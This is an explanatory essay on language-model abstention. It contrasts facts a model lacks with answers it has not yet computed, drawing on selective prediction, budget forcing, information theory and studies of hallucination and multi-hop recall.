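# Not Knowing and Not Computing: When a Language Model Should Think Longer and When It Should Abstain

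## How a language model answers, and what it means for it to abstain

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, over and over, which piece of text comes next. Such models run behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Sometimes a model replies "I don't know", and it might give that reply to any of these questions:

- On what day was a certain village schoolteacher born, whose name appears on one or two web pages?
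- What is 4,827,193,056 times 7,310,562,948?
- A train leaves at noon and travels at 80 kilometres an hour. When does it arrive?

More thinking could clearly help with the multiplication, because the question contains both numbers and the rules of arithmetic appeared many times in the model's training data. It seems less likely to help with the birthday. If the model never learned the date during training, no amount of thinking will produce it, though thinking might help if the model did learn the date and it is merely hard to retrieve. The train question can't be answered as it stands because it leaves out the distance. More thinking may help a model detect that omission, but it can't supply the distance.

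So a sensible model would give up fairly quickly on the birthday, keep calculating the product, and ask how far the train has to go. This is difficult because all three questions can lead to wrong answers and similarly low confidence.

### Weights, tokens and the forward pass

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed while the model answers. It reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. To produce a new token, the model runs a forward pass. It turns the tokens so far into lists of numbers, sends these through a stack of layers that combine them with the weights, and ends with a probability for every token it could write next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) explains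 that a model can process a whole question in one parallel pass but must write its output one token at a time, with a pass for each.

Each pass does a nearly fixed amount of work. *Cheaply Evaluating Inference Efficiency Metrics for Autoregressive Transformer APIs* (2023) gives the arithmetic for a standard transformer, the design behind most current language models. With *l* layers and a width of *h* (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token), producing the next token after *i* earlier ones takes

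24*h*²*l* × (1 + *i*/6*h*)

operations. Only *i* changes as the model writes, and its effect is small at first. At a width of 8,192, a thousand earlier tokens add about 2% to the cost of the next one, and ten thousand add about 20%. The difficulty of the question does not appear in the formula at all. A predictable "the" gets as many layers as the leading digit of a twenty-digit product.

One exception is the design in *Adaptive Computation Depth via Learned Token Routing in Transformers* (2026), which varies the processing from token to token. In small tests on predicting text character by character, it saved 14 to 23% of the layer operations with less than 0.5% loss of quality. But most models have a fixed depth and get extra computation by writing. *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models* (2026) calls this a workaround that moves into the text the repeated steps that the layers cannot perform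 internally. For example, a model that multiplies step by step writes down a partial product, which the next pass reads and builds on. Thinking, in this technical sense, is the intermediate text that a model generates before its answer, and more of it means more computation.

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, offer a good picture of the arrangement. Imagine someone in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds. In each interval they can read the board and add one word. They can still solve long problems, provided they write down what they will need next. The board corresponds to the tokens, which are the only thing that carries information from one pass to the next. (Models do keep a cache of earlier calculations to save time, but it holds nothing that they could not recompute from the tokens.)

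A model's notes can be good enough to continue from without recording how it got there, or meaning what a stranger would take them to mean. Levy and colleagues give the example of a program that adds ten to every intermediate number it writes and subtracts ten when it reads the number back. It reaches the right result even though its notes look wrong. So if a model's thinking contains the words "I'm not sure about this", they are a clue to its chances of being right, but they need checking against how often it is in fact right.

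The extra steps matter a great deal for arithmetic. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), models with little or no thinking did very well at addition, but none scored above 60% on multiplication. Models with longer thinking did better, and used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation.

More steps also mean more places to slip. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, asked three thinking models to multiply 7,869 by longer and longer numbers. Accuracy stayed near perfect for short numbers and then fell away. Their explanation is that small errors in attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens, build up until one of them tips the output to a wrong digit. A two-parameter curve based on this idea fitted the multiplication results well. They also found that a prompt telling the weakest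 of their Gemini models to rewrite each number as a polynomial, which labels every digit with its place, lifted it above a stronger model with an ordinary prompt. That is hard to square with the view that the weaker model simply could not multiply. (In practice either model could write a short program to do the sum.)

### How people set a budget

Generating tokens takes time and money, so someone has to decide how many to allow for each question. A budget is a limit on the tokens, time, money or tool calls a model may use to answer a question. Docker makes software for running AI agents, and its *Budget* describes how developers can cap a run in money, tokens or working time.

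The crudest way to limit a model's thinking is a hard cap on tokens. OpenAI says its models may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of thinking tokens, depending on the problem. If the cap is too low, the model can run out before it writes any visible answer, and the customer still pays. OpenAI suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens to begin with. A careless evaluator could easily mistake a blank reply for an abstention.

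The more common control is an effort setting, with values such as low, medium, high and max. Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* describes the equivalent levels as relative guidelines, not strict token guarantees. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, effort affects how readily and how deeply Claude thinks, but the model decides on each request whether to think at all. So the model already makes part of the decision about when to think longer. For long tasks, developers can also give Claude an advisory token limit, described in Anthropic's *Task budgets*. The model receives a running countdown of the tokens left and can pace itself, though it may exceed the limit.

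Researchers who want to measure the effect of thinking need tighter control than this. Many use budget forcing, a technique from *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025). To stop a model's thinking, they insert the marker that ends it, so the model has to answer with whatever it has. To extend the thinking, they suppress that marker when the model is about to produce it and append the word "Wait". In the paper's example, a model counts two r's in "raspberry", then rereads the word after "Wait" and finds three. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, forcing the paper's model to continue raised its score from 50% to 57%. That is two more problems, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The improvement flattened out after about six extensions, and suppressing the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

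### Abstention and confidence

A model abstains when it declines to give an answer, but papers differ on which replies count as abstaining. *TRAPSBench* (2026), a test in which models answer physics questions about videos, treats a reply that hedges but still commits to "left" as an answer. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a broader definition of abstaining that includes replies that make assumptions or point out a flaw in the question. If a model responds to the train question with "Assuming a trip of 160 kilometres, it arrives at 2 pm," the broader definition would count this as abstaining, but *TRAPSBench* probably would not. Abstention rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare without checking the instructions given to graders.

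Abstentions also differ in what they are for. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) distinguish questions that nobody could answer with the information given from questions that a particular model would get wrong. The train question is the first kind, and the schoolteacher's birthday is the second, since the teacher's family knows it.

To decide when to abstain, a system needs a measure of confidence, which is an estimate of the probability that the model's answer is correct. The system can use the probability that the model gives to the tokens of its answer, or a second, smaller program trained to predict the model's mistakes. It can also ask the model how confident it is, but *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites earlier findings that the confidence models express in words is often too high.

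A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches the actual rate of correct answers, so that about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right. As Kamath and colleagues point out, choosing which questions to answer depends mostly on ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. Calibration doesn't guarantee this ranking. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every question is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify its errors. If a model instead reported 90% whenever it was right and 80% whenever it was wrong, it would be poorly calibrated, yet a cutoff at 85% would remove every mistake.

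### Coverage and selective accuracy

The usual rule is to answer when confidence reaches a threshold and abstain otherwise. Coverage is the share of questions the model then answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. The table shows ten invented questions, ordered from highest to lowest confidence. The last two columns give coverage and selective accuracy when the threshold is set at that row's confidence, so that the model answers that question and all those above it.

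| Question | Confidence | Correct? | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | yes | 10% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.94 | yes | 20% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.90 | yes | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.86 | yes | 40% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.75 | no | 50% | 80% |
| 6 | 0.70 | yes | 60% | 83% |
| 7 | 0.55 | yes | 70% | 86% |
| 8 | 0.40 | no | 80% | 75% |
| 9 | 0.30 | no | 90% | 67% |
| 10 | 0.10 | no | 100% | 60% |

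If the model answers every question, it gets 60% right. A threshold of 0.55 removes three wrong answers and raises selective accuracy to 86%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 lowers selective accuracy to 80%, because the two additional answers it removes were both right. The confident mistake on question 5 is removed only at a threshold of 0.86, where the model answers just four of the ten questions.

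Real systems face the same tradeoff. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) reports averages for eleven models on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. When the models had to answer every question, reasoning step by step, they got 86.9% right. A method that first assessed confidence and answered only when it was above 0.90 had 87.6% coverage and 89.7% selective accuracy. Wrong answers fell from 13.1% of all questions to 8.9%, but right answers also fell, from 86.9% to about 79%, so the method lost roughly two right answers for each wrong one it prevented. Whether that is worthwhile, and where the threshold should go, depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than none.

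### From fixed predictors to models that can think longer

The idea of a predictor that may decline to answer is much older than language models. Researchers trace it to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on the reject option, and the field is now called selective prediction. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) applied the idea to modern neural networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. Their system has two parts, a classifier *f* that labels an image and a selection function *g* that either accepts the label or replaces it with "don't know". They took *f* as given and used a sample of labelled images to choose a threshold for *g* that would guarantee a chosen error rate with high probability. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the system could label almost 60% of the images with a 99.9% probability guarantee that the correct label would be missing from the network's top five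 guesses for at most 2% of those it labelled.

A guarantee of this kind holds only if new questions resemble the sample. Kamath and colleagues studied what happens when they don't by training a model to answer questions about one set of passages, then testing it on an equal mix of familiar and unfamiliar material. The model was overconfident on the unfamiliar part. When they used its own probabilities to decide which questions it should answer, it could answer 48% of them while keeping 80% accuracy on the questions it answered. A small separate program, trained partly on other unfamiliar material to predict the model's errors, raised this to 56%. Ranking every correct answer above every wrong one would have raised it to 75%.

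In work of this sort, the amount of computation the predictor uses is usually fixed. The network processes the image or passage and produces an answer, and the only remaining decision is whether to show it. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) trains the classifier and the selection function together, which changes what the network learns, but the network still cannot compute for longer on a hard case.

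A thinking model can also put off answering and keep thinking. Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025), in *Is That Your Final Answer?*, examined this with two open models on the AIME24 problems, using budget forcing to vary the thinking from 500 to 8,000 tokens. With a high confidence threshold and little thinking, the models answered few problems and got nearly all of those right. With more thinking they answered more, sometimes at lower selective accuracy. Jurayj and colleagues attribute the drop to the larger number of problems answered, not to thinking making the models worse. Coverage and selective accuracy therefore depend on the thinking budget as well as the threshold. A system can also abstain before the thinking starts, partway through or at the end, as Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) set out in *Knowing When to Quit*.

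A confidence figure therefore means little unless we know how many tokens the model used to reach it. After fifty tokens, a model might have 5% confidence in both its answer to the multiplication and its guess at the schoolteacher's birthday, and a fixed threshold would treat the two alike. After 20,000 tokens, its confidence in the multiplication could be 90%, while its confidence in the birthday might still be 5%.

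## Whether not knowing and not having worked it out are different things

When a model has little confidence in its answers about the schoolteacher's birthday and the ten-digit product, we would naturally say that it doesn't know the birthday but hasn't worked out the product yet. Standard theories of knowledge and information have trouble with that distinction because they treat anything that follows from the knowledge or information you have as something you already have.

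### Logical omniscience

Logicians usually describe knowledge in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. An agent knows a statement if it is true in every world the agent considers possible. Suppose you know that your keys are in the kitchen or the car, and that they aren't in the car. The keys are in the kitchen in every world that fits both facts, so you also know that they're in the kitchen.

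Halpern and Pucella point out in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* that this works for every deduction, however long, so the agent knows all the consequences of what it knows. It also knows every truth of logic, since those hold in every world. It would know the product of two ten-digit numbers as soon as it understood the question, and it could never learn anything by thinking. This is the problem of logical omniscience, which *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) traces to a 1962 book by the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka.

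Real agents are not like this. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) notes that he can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White has a forced win. He also mentions another rule from formal accounts of knowledge, under which an agent that doesn't know something knows that it doesn't. Such an agent would have no trouble deciding when to abstain.

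Halpern and Pucella compare four ways of weakening the theory. We could list the statements the agent knows, require the agent to be aware of a statement before it can know it, or let the agent consider worlds that break the laws of logic. The fourth way, algorithmic knowledge, comes closest to describing a language model. It gives the agent an algorithm that returns "yes", "no" or "?" when we ask about a statement. If the algorithm is sound, "yes" guarantees that the statement follows from the agent's information and "no" guarantees that it doesn't, while "?" guarantees neither.

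A model's "I don't know" could mean that the model lacks what it needs to answer, or that it hasn't worked out whether it has what it needs. The first meaning would be right for a birthday the model never learned, and the second for a multiplication it stopped halfway through.

In *The Complexity of Limited Belief Reasoning*, Chen, Saffidine and Schwering (2018) study agents whose beliefs are defined as only what they can derive at a given level, which roughly measures the depth of their reasoning. Raising the level can give an agent new beliefs even if it receives no new facts.

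### Knowing as having a feasible method

Aaronson complains that a bare list of known statements doesn't explain why an agent knows one thing and not another. His own proposal starts from an example by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. You can probably check in your head that 43 × 37 equals 1591, since it is (40 + 3)(40 − 3), or 1600 − 9. Finding the prime factors of 1591 is much harder, although the fact you need is the same one. The example leaves it unclear whether you know the factors of 1591.

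For Aaronson, knowing an answer mostly means knowing how to produce it in a reasonable time. To judge whether someone knows how, we have to look at a whole family of similar questions. We can answer questions of the form "does *a* × *b* equal *c*?" quickly with the method taught in school, which takes about *n*² steps for *n*-digit numbers. When Aaronson wrote, the best known method for finding the prime factors of *N* took a number of steps that grew far faster than that. So a person can, without paradox, have a fast method for checking products but not for finding prime factors. Similarly, knowing Spanish means being able to cope with an unlimited supply of sentences at normal speed.

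He also gives a larger example. In 2011 the largest known prime was 2^43,112,609 − 1. The next prime after it is just as well defined, and a simple program is certain to find it eventually. But nobody would have called that number a known prime, because nobody had a provably fast way to find it.

Having all the consequences of its know-how need not make an agent omniscient, since it can still be unable to compute most things. If you can compute two functions efficiently, you can also compute their sum efficiently, and you can keep building new functions this way without end. In 1965 Alan Cobham wrote down a set of such rules for efficient computation. All the functions they yield can be computed in polynomial time, and they yield every function that can, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input.

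Aaronson accepts that there is no sharp line between what you know at once and what you would know after some thought, or between what you know unprompted and what you know only when asked. These distinctions also don't always coincide. You have probably seen before that 91 is composite (it is 7 × 13) but may need a moment to remember it, whereas you can tell immediately that 83,190 is composite, even though you have probably never come across that fact. Recalling a fact can therefore take longer than deriving one, so the time an answer takes is a poor guide to whether it was remembered or worked out.

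One of the objections Aaronson answers is that the same question belongs to many families. For example, "Is 432,150 composite?" is hard if you treat it as a question about an arbitrary large number, but trivial once you notice the final 0. He replies that the agent needs a fast method for some family that contains the question, and must also recognise that the question belongs to it. This fits language models well. The Gemini model multiplied better when prompted to rewrite the numbers as polynomials, so it could evidently use that method but needed someone to point it out.

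One possible objection is that Aaronson has only moved the problem, because it is unclear how an agent that already knows how to compute everything in some large class could ever learn a new algorithm. He replies that an agent can have an ability without knowing that it has it, and admits that a full account would also have to explain knowledge of algorithms. But some failures can be explained without that account. For example, you may be unable to factor a huge number because no fast method exists.

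Complexity theory is harder to apply to a single question, because it classifies problems by how the work grows as the questions get longer, and a single question has no growth rate. Perfect play on an ordinary chessboard might take 10^60 steps, but that number is a constant, so the theory gives no reason why someone who knows the rules shouldn't play perfectly. Aaronson replies that growth rates usually track practical difficulty, but he concedes that complexity theory has not come close to solving the problem of logical omniscience.

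With a language model we can be more concrete, because it has an actual budget. We can ask whether it produces the answer within 20,000 tokens. The price is that what it "knows" then changes whenever someone changes the setting, and the change can be large. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), open models lost between 52 and 82 percentage points of accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems when the experimenters erased their thinking before the answer. The weights and the questions stayed the same. (Erasure is a blunt test, since a model trained to think first may do worse without its notes than it could have done with different training.)

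### What a computation adds

In *Two Puzzles About Computation*, Abramsky (2014) asks why anyone computes. The obvious answer is to gain information, but the program and its input already imply the output, so it is unclear what there is to gain. He recalls an eminent physicist who demanded to know how information could increase in a computation when, according to Claude Shannon's information theory, it cannot. Abramsky had no very convincing reply at the time.

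His later answer is that computation turns implicit knowledge into explicit knowledge. The expression "4,827,193,056 × 7,310,562,948" picks out exactly one number, and so does the string of digits you get by multiplying. Someone with only the expression knows the number implicitly. Multiplying takes steps and memory, but it makes the knowledge explicit, so they can see at a glance how large the number is or copy it into a form.

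This seems right as far as it goes, but it doesn't measure the gain. Shannon's theory can't measure it either. In that theory the entropy *H*(*Y*) is a measure of how uncertain *Y* is, in bits, and the mutual information

*I*(*X*;*Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y*|*X*)

is the amount by which learning *X* reduces that uncertainty. The data-processing inequality states that *I*(*t*(*X*);*Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*;*Y*) for any function *t*. Nothing you do to *X* can make it more informative about *Y*.

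Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, ask us to imagine that we have intercepted an opponent's encrypted messages. By Shannon's measure these are highly informative about the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. To everyone else they are noise. The trouble lies in the definition of entropy, which assumes the best prediction that any function at all could make. Xu and colleagues replace "any function at all" with a set *V* of predictors that a particular observer can actually use:

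*H*ᵥ(*Y*|*X*) = the smallest average of −log *f*(*y*|*x*) that any *f* in *V* achieves

*I*ᵥ(*X*→*Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*|∅) − *H*ᵥ(*Y*|*X*)

Here *f*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the predictor *f* assigns to the true outcome *y* given *x*, and ∅ means no input. The second quantity, predictive V-information, is how much knowing *X* improves the best prediction this observer can make. If *V* contains every function, it equals Shannon's mutual information.

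Suppose an opponent will attack on Monday or Tuesday with equal probability, and a long encrypted message names the day. Before seeing the message, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty. If the observer can't break the cipher, seeing the message leaves the odds at 50:50, so the V-information is zero. Once the message is decrypted, the same observer can name the day, so the V-information rises to 1 bit. Shannon's measure gives 1 bit in both cases. V-information therefore violates the data-processing inequality, which Xu and colleagues regard as a merit because it allows computation to create usable information.

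Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, go on to separate what an observer can learn from data and what will always look random to it. They consider every program *P* that runs within a time limit *T* and assigns probabilities to the data *X*, and choose the one that minimises

|*P*| + E[log 1/*P*(*X*)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of further bits needed to specify the data given the program. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity of the data, which measures the structure the observer can extract. The second is the data's time-bounded entropy. Both depend on *T*.

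Pseudorandom generators show how much *T* can matter. A generator stretches a short random seed of *k* bits into a much longer string of *n* bits. An observer with unlimited computing power would find only *k* bits of randomness in the string. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer limited to polynomial time, the time-bounded entropy is almost *n* and the epiplexity is close to a small constant. That observer can't predict the next bit noticeably better than chance, even though the seed determines every bit.

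They found something similar when they trained language models on cellular automata, which are simple rules for updating a row of cells, each either 0 or 1. The models were given a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 updates. Under one rule they soon predicted as well as possible, and under another they improved slowly but steadily. They made no progress under a third, called rule 30. All three rules determine the answer completely, and anyone can work it out with 48 × 64 = 3,072 look-ups in a table of eight entries. But the models had to give the final row directly and couldn't write out the rows in between. Someone who saw only their predictions for rule 30 could easily have concluded that the answers were random.

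### Why thinking can't supply an arbitrary fact

If computation can create usable information, perhaps enough of it could produce the schoolteacher's birthday. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, argue that it can't. Their argument has these steps:

1. The birthday is an arbitrary fact. There are *m* possible answers, all equally likely, and neither the question nor the answers to other questions favour any of them.
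2. The weights don't change while the model answers, so anything the model has learned about the birthday is already in them.
3. Thinking consists of querying the model and using what it writes. It draws on no other source.
4. Therefore the true answer can affect the model's reply only by way of the weights, and thinking can't add information about the answer that the weights lack.

Write *A* for the true answer, *M* for the trained model, *T* now for the text of its thinking, *R* for its final reply and *c* for the question. The data-processing inequality then gives

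*I*(*A*;*R*|*c*) ≤ *I*(*A*;*T*|*c*) ≤ *I*(*A*;*M*|*c*)

The proof goes through the model's thinking one query at a time. Given the weights and the text so far, the probabilities of what the model writes next do not depend on the teacher's actual birthday, so no step adds information about the birthday.

Fano's inequality, a standard result, turns this into a limit on accuracy:

P(*R* ≠ *A*|*c*) ≥ 1 − (*I*(*A*;*M*|*c*) + log 2) / log *m*

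If we want only the day of the year, *m* is 365 and log *m* is about 8.5 bits. A model whose weights contain no information about the birthday must then fail at least 88% of the time. It will actually do much worse, since a blind guess is right once in 365 times. If the model had learned only the month, it would have about 3.6 bits, and the formula would allow an accuracy of up to 54%, though the model could expect only about 3%. The bound is therefore a poor forecast of accuracy, but it matters because thinking longer doesn't change it.

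An abstention counts as a failure in this formula, so Zhao and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the share of questions answered wrongly. It equals the share of questions answered minus the maximum accuracy. If a model has learned nothing about a set of birthdays but answers 90% of the questions about them, it answers at least 78% of all the questions wrongly. It can reduce that share substantially only by abstaining more.

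### How far the premises hold

Few real questions are as arbitrary as this. Some answers are easy to guess, and Zhao and colleagues allow for that with a version of the bound that uses the entropy of the answer:

P(*R* ≠ *A*|*c*) ≥ (*H*(*A*|*c*) − *I*(*A*;*M*|*c*) − log 2) / log *m*

If nearly everyone in the village spoke French, the teacher's first language has low entropy, so a guess will probably be right even if the model has stored no facts about the teacher.

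A model can also infer a fact from others it has learned. If it learned that the teacher had a twin, and separately learned the twin's birthday, it can work out the teacher's birthday. The inequality still holds, but the upper bound is no longer near zero. One of Zhao and colleagues' test questions asks who would have been prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. The answer may not appear in the training data, but a model can work it out from her year of birth and the dates of British governments.

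The assumption that thinking draws on no source beyond the weights fails when the model can search the web. The ceiling then depends on what the weights and the search results together contain. A calculator helps greatly with multiplication, but its output depends only on what the model types into it, so it can't raise the ceiling for a question about someone's birthday.

Thinking only processes what is already there, but it can still take a model from a hopeless guess to near certainty on a multiplication problem. The question fixes the product, so *H*(*A*|*c*) and every other term in the chain of inequalities are zero, and thinking adds no Shannon information. The lower limit on errors is negative, so it rules nothing out. The argument shows that thinking can't help with the birthday only because there is nothing from which to derive it.

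*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a related point but defines information differently, so that a step of reasoning can add information by drawing out what the context implies. It proves that reasoning which strictly conserves this kind of information can only rephrase. The result follows almost directly from the definitions, but these definitions are closer to what people usually mean when they say they learned something by thinking about it.

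In a recall failure, the weights contain the fact but the model doesn't produce it when asked. The bound is high in these cases, but it only limits how much the model can extract in total. It doesn't guarantee how much the model extracts in its first fifty tokens, so *I*(*A*;*T*|*c*) can start far below *I*(*A*;*M*|*c*) and climb as the model thinks for longer. Zhao and colleagues accept this, and call such cases compute-limited rather than information-limited. When they let GPT-5 think a little instead of hardly at all, its accuracy on a set of obscure factual questions rose from 20% to 41%, with no change to its weights and no access to outside sources.

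Researchers can't determine the ceiling from a particular model, because mutual information is an average over the possible facts and the models that training might have produced. They have only one model and one actual fact, such as the day a teacher was born. If accuracy stops rising as the model thinks longer, the model may lack the fact, or it may have the fact but be unable to retrieve it with this kind of thinking.

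### How far the distinction depends on the budget

Part of the distinction holds however much computing power a model has. A fact is missing if it isn't in the weights and nothing in them implies it, and even unlimited computing power wouldn't recover it. In a computation failure, the answer follows from what the model has but the model doesn't derive it, and whether this happens depends on its computing budget. A model that must answer at once fails on the rule 30 row, but it should be routine for one that has room to write out 3,072 cells and copies them carefully.

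The distinction is harder to apply when an answer follows from what the model has, but only through an infeasible computation. Suppose the training data contained a cryptographic hash of a random 20-character password. A hash is a kind of fingerprint that is easy to compute from the password but infeasible to reverse. It almost certainly matches only one password of that length, so by Shannon's measure a model that memorised the hash has nearly all the information about the password. In practice, the model is barely more able to find the password than one that never saw the hash. Strictly speaking, this is a computation failure, but the model should abstain, as it would if it were missing a fact.

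Choosing a response therefore depends less on whether the answer is in the model in principle than on whether the model can reach it with the computation it is allowed. This is definite for a given model, question and compute limit, though changing the limit can change the result. A model limited to fifty tokens and without a calculator would be right to give up on the ten-digit multiplication too.

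## The kinds of failure and the tests that tell them apart

A wrong answer doesn't show whether the model lacked the fact, couldn't retrieve it or needed more reasoning than it was allowed. An experimenter can change one thing at a time, such as the wording of the question, the facts in the prompt or the amount of reasoning allowed, and see whether the answer improves. The table lists five cases and a result that would identify each.

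| Failure | Example | What would reveal it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Missing fact:** the fact isn't in the weights, and nothing in them implies it | The village schoolteacher's birthday | Repeated samples disagree and hints don't help, but the model answers correctly once the prompt contains the fact | Search, or abstain |
| **Recall failure:** the weights contain the fact, but the model doesn't produce it when asked | Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club? (Oasis) | The model produces the fact when the prompt resembles the text it learned from | Rephrase the question, think longer, or search |
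| **Facts not combined:** the model knows each fact but doesn't use them together | In what year was the director of *Jaws* born? | The model answers a separate question about each fact correctly | Think in steps, or put the facts in the prompt |
| **Computation failure:** the answer follows from what the model has, but the model doesn't derive it within its budget | 4,827,193,056 × 7,310,562,948 | The model gets it right with a larger budget or a calculator | Think longer, run code, or abstain if neither is possible |
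| **Unanswerable question:** the question has no determinate answer given the information available, whatever the budget | When does the train arrive, if nobody says how far it has to go? | Several answers fit the question equally well, or none does | Point out the flaw, or ask for what is missing |

Failing to combine facts is strictly a kind of computation failure, because the answer follows from facts the model already has. It has its own row because it is easy to mistake for ignorance, and because putting the facts in the prompt can fix it.

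None of these tests is enough alone. Repeated sampling, for example, can show that a model's answers are unstable, but not why. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. They also asked it how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model was missing a fact in the first case and had failed to count in the second.

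Supplying the fact separates those two cases, but it fixes the error whether the fact was missing or the model failed to recall it. To tell these apart, we need a hint that doesn't contain the answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026), the source of the Oasis question, gives the model the Wikipedia passage that leads up to the fact and lets it continue. If the model reliably produces the fact, it was almost certainly in the weights. If not, the fact may still be there, since a better hint might have worked.

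### Where the errors come from

Kalai and colleagues also ask why models make such errors. Their mathematical analysis is about base models, which have completed only the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text.

One cause is arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, showed that the fraction of such facts a base model gets wrong should roughly match the fraction of them that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, we should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

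Facts that appear only once in the training text matter, even though the model could memorise them, because they indicate how many facts never appeared at all. Suppose you record birds in a wood for a week, and a fifth of your sightings are of species you saw only once. A good estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing, is that about a fifth of your next sightings will be of species you haven't seen yet. Similarly, a model that saw many birthdays only once will face many questions about birthdays it never saw. It guesses the answers because it imitates its training text, where people who mention a birthday usually state a date.

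Kalai and colleagues extend the result to questions for which "I don't know" is an acceptable reply. With probability at least 99%,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*w* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, *w* is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), *N* is the number of training examples, and *δ* measures miscalibration. If *s* is 20% and *N* is a hundred million, the second and third terms subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, leaving 18% minus *δ*. Kalai and colleagues expect *δ* to be small for a base model.

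The bound doesn't make errors inevitable. A program that looks up answers in a database and says "I don't know" when it finds none makes no errors, though its *δ* is large. Later training can also push a model towards abstaining. So the formula explains where the guesses come from, but it doesn't limit how reliable a finished product can be.

Kalai and colleagues attribute the miscounted Ds to a different cause, a model poorly suited to the task. DeepSeek-V3 receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that thinks before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D. In the table's terms this looks like a computation failure, and a web search probably wouldn't have helped V3. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of thinking longer, because R1 was also trained differently.

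Some problems, like recovering the hashed password, are too hard for any feasible computation. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking a model to decrypt a message without the secret key. If the encryption is secure, no efficient method beats chance, so a model that offers a decryption will almost always be wrong. They therefore count "I don't know" as a valid answer. With the key, decryption would be a routine calculation.

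Errors that a model copies from its training data fit the table badly. A model that has learned a popular misconception may lack the true fact, but it will give the same wrong answer every time, so repeated sampling will suggest that it has the fact.

### Errors despite knowledge

In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to separate ignorance from other errors. They asked three small open models general-knowledge questions, putting each question to each model six times. They treated a model as knowing the answer if it was right every time and as not knowing it if it was never right. They left out questions with mixed results.

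They then asked the known questions again with different lead-ins. One showed the model wrong answers to other questions first, while another asked for entirely factual and precise answers. The models now got 4 to 24% of the known questions wrong, depending on the model, the lead-in and the set of questions. Even when asked for factual answers, the models got 4 to 12% wrong. For example, a Gemma model that had correctly called a solid with five flat faces a pentahedron now called it a pentagon.

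Finally, Simhi and colleagues added an instruction to be factual regardless of any issues in the text. This corrected 9 to 51% of the errors on known questions, but only about 1 to 3% of those on unknown ones. This suggests that better wording can bring out knowledge but can't create it, although the contrast partly reflects how they chose the questions. They had selected the known questions because the models could answer them with a suitable prompt, so another change of prompt was likely to correct some errors. The questions they left out are probably the ones where it is hardest to tell whether a model knows the answer.

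They also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations to sort cases into right answers, errors made despite knowing the answer, and errors from ignorance. Accuracy was around 50% with most lead-ins and 60 to 70% with the one that showed wrong answers, compared with 33% by chance. So the activations contain some information about the kind of error, but not enough to rely on.

### Knowing the facts without using them together

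In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions like the one about the director of *Jaws*. They kept a question only if the model could answer every component question correctly, then asked the combined question with thinking turned off. On questions that joined two facts, models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families were right only 37 to 64% of the time. When the prompt stated the facts, using invented names so that memory couldn't help, the same models got every two-fact question right, so their difficulty was in combining facts from memory.

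Having all the necessary facts in the prompt was no longer enough as the chains grew longer. With six facts to join, Kimi was right 29% of the time and the other two models did no better than chance. That points to a shortage of computation, since a model with thinking turned off can't write down the intermediate results.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier studies that looked inside models in these cases. Some found that the model had identified the intermediate item, which would be Steven Spielberg in the *Jaws* question, but that its later layers often didn't use it.

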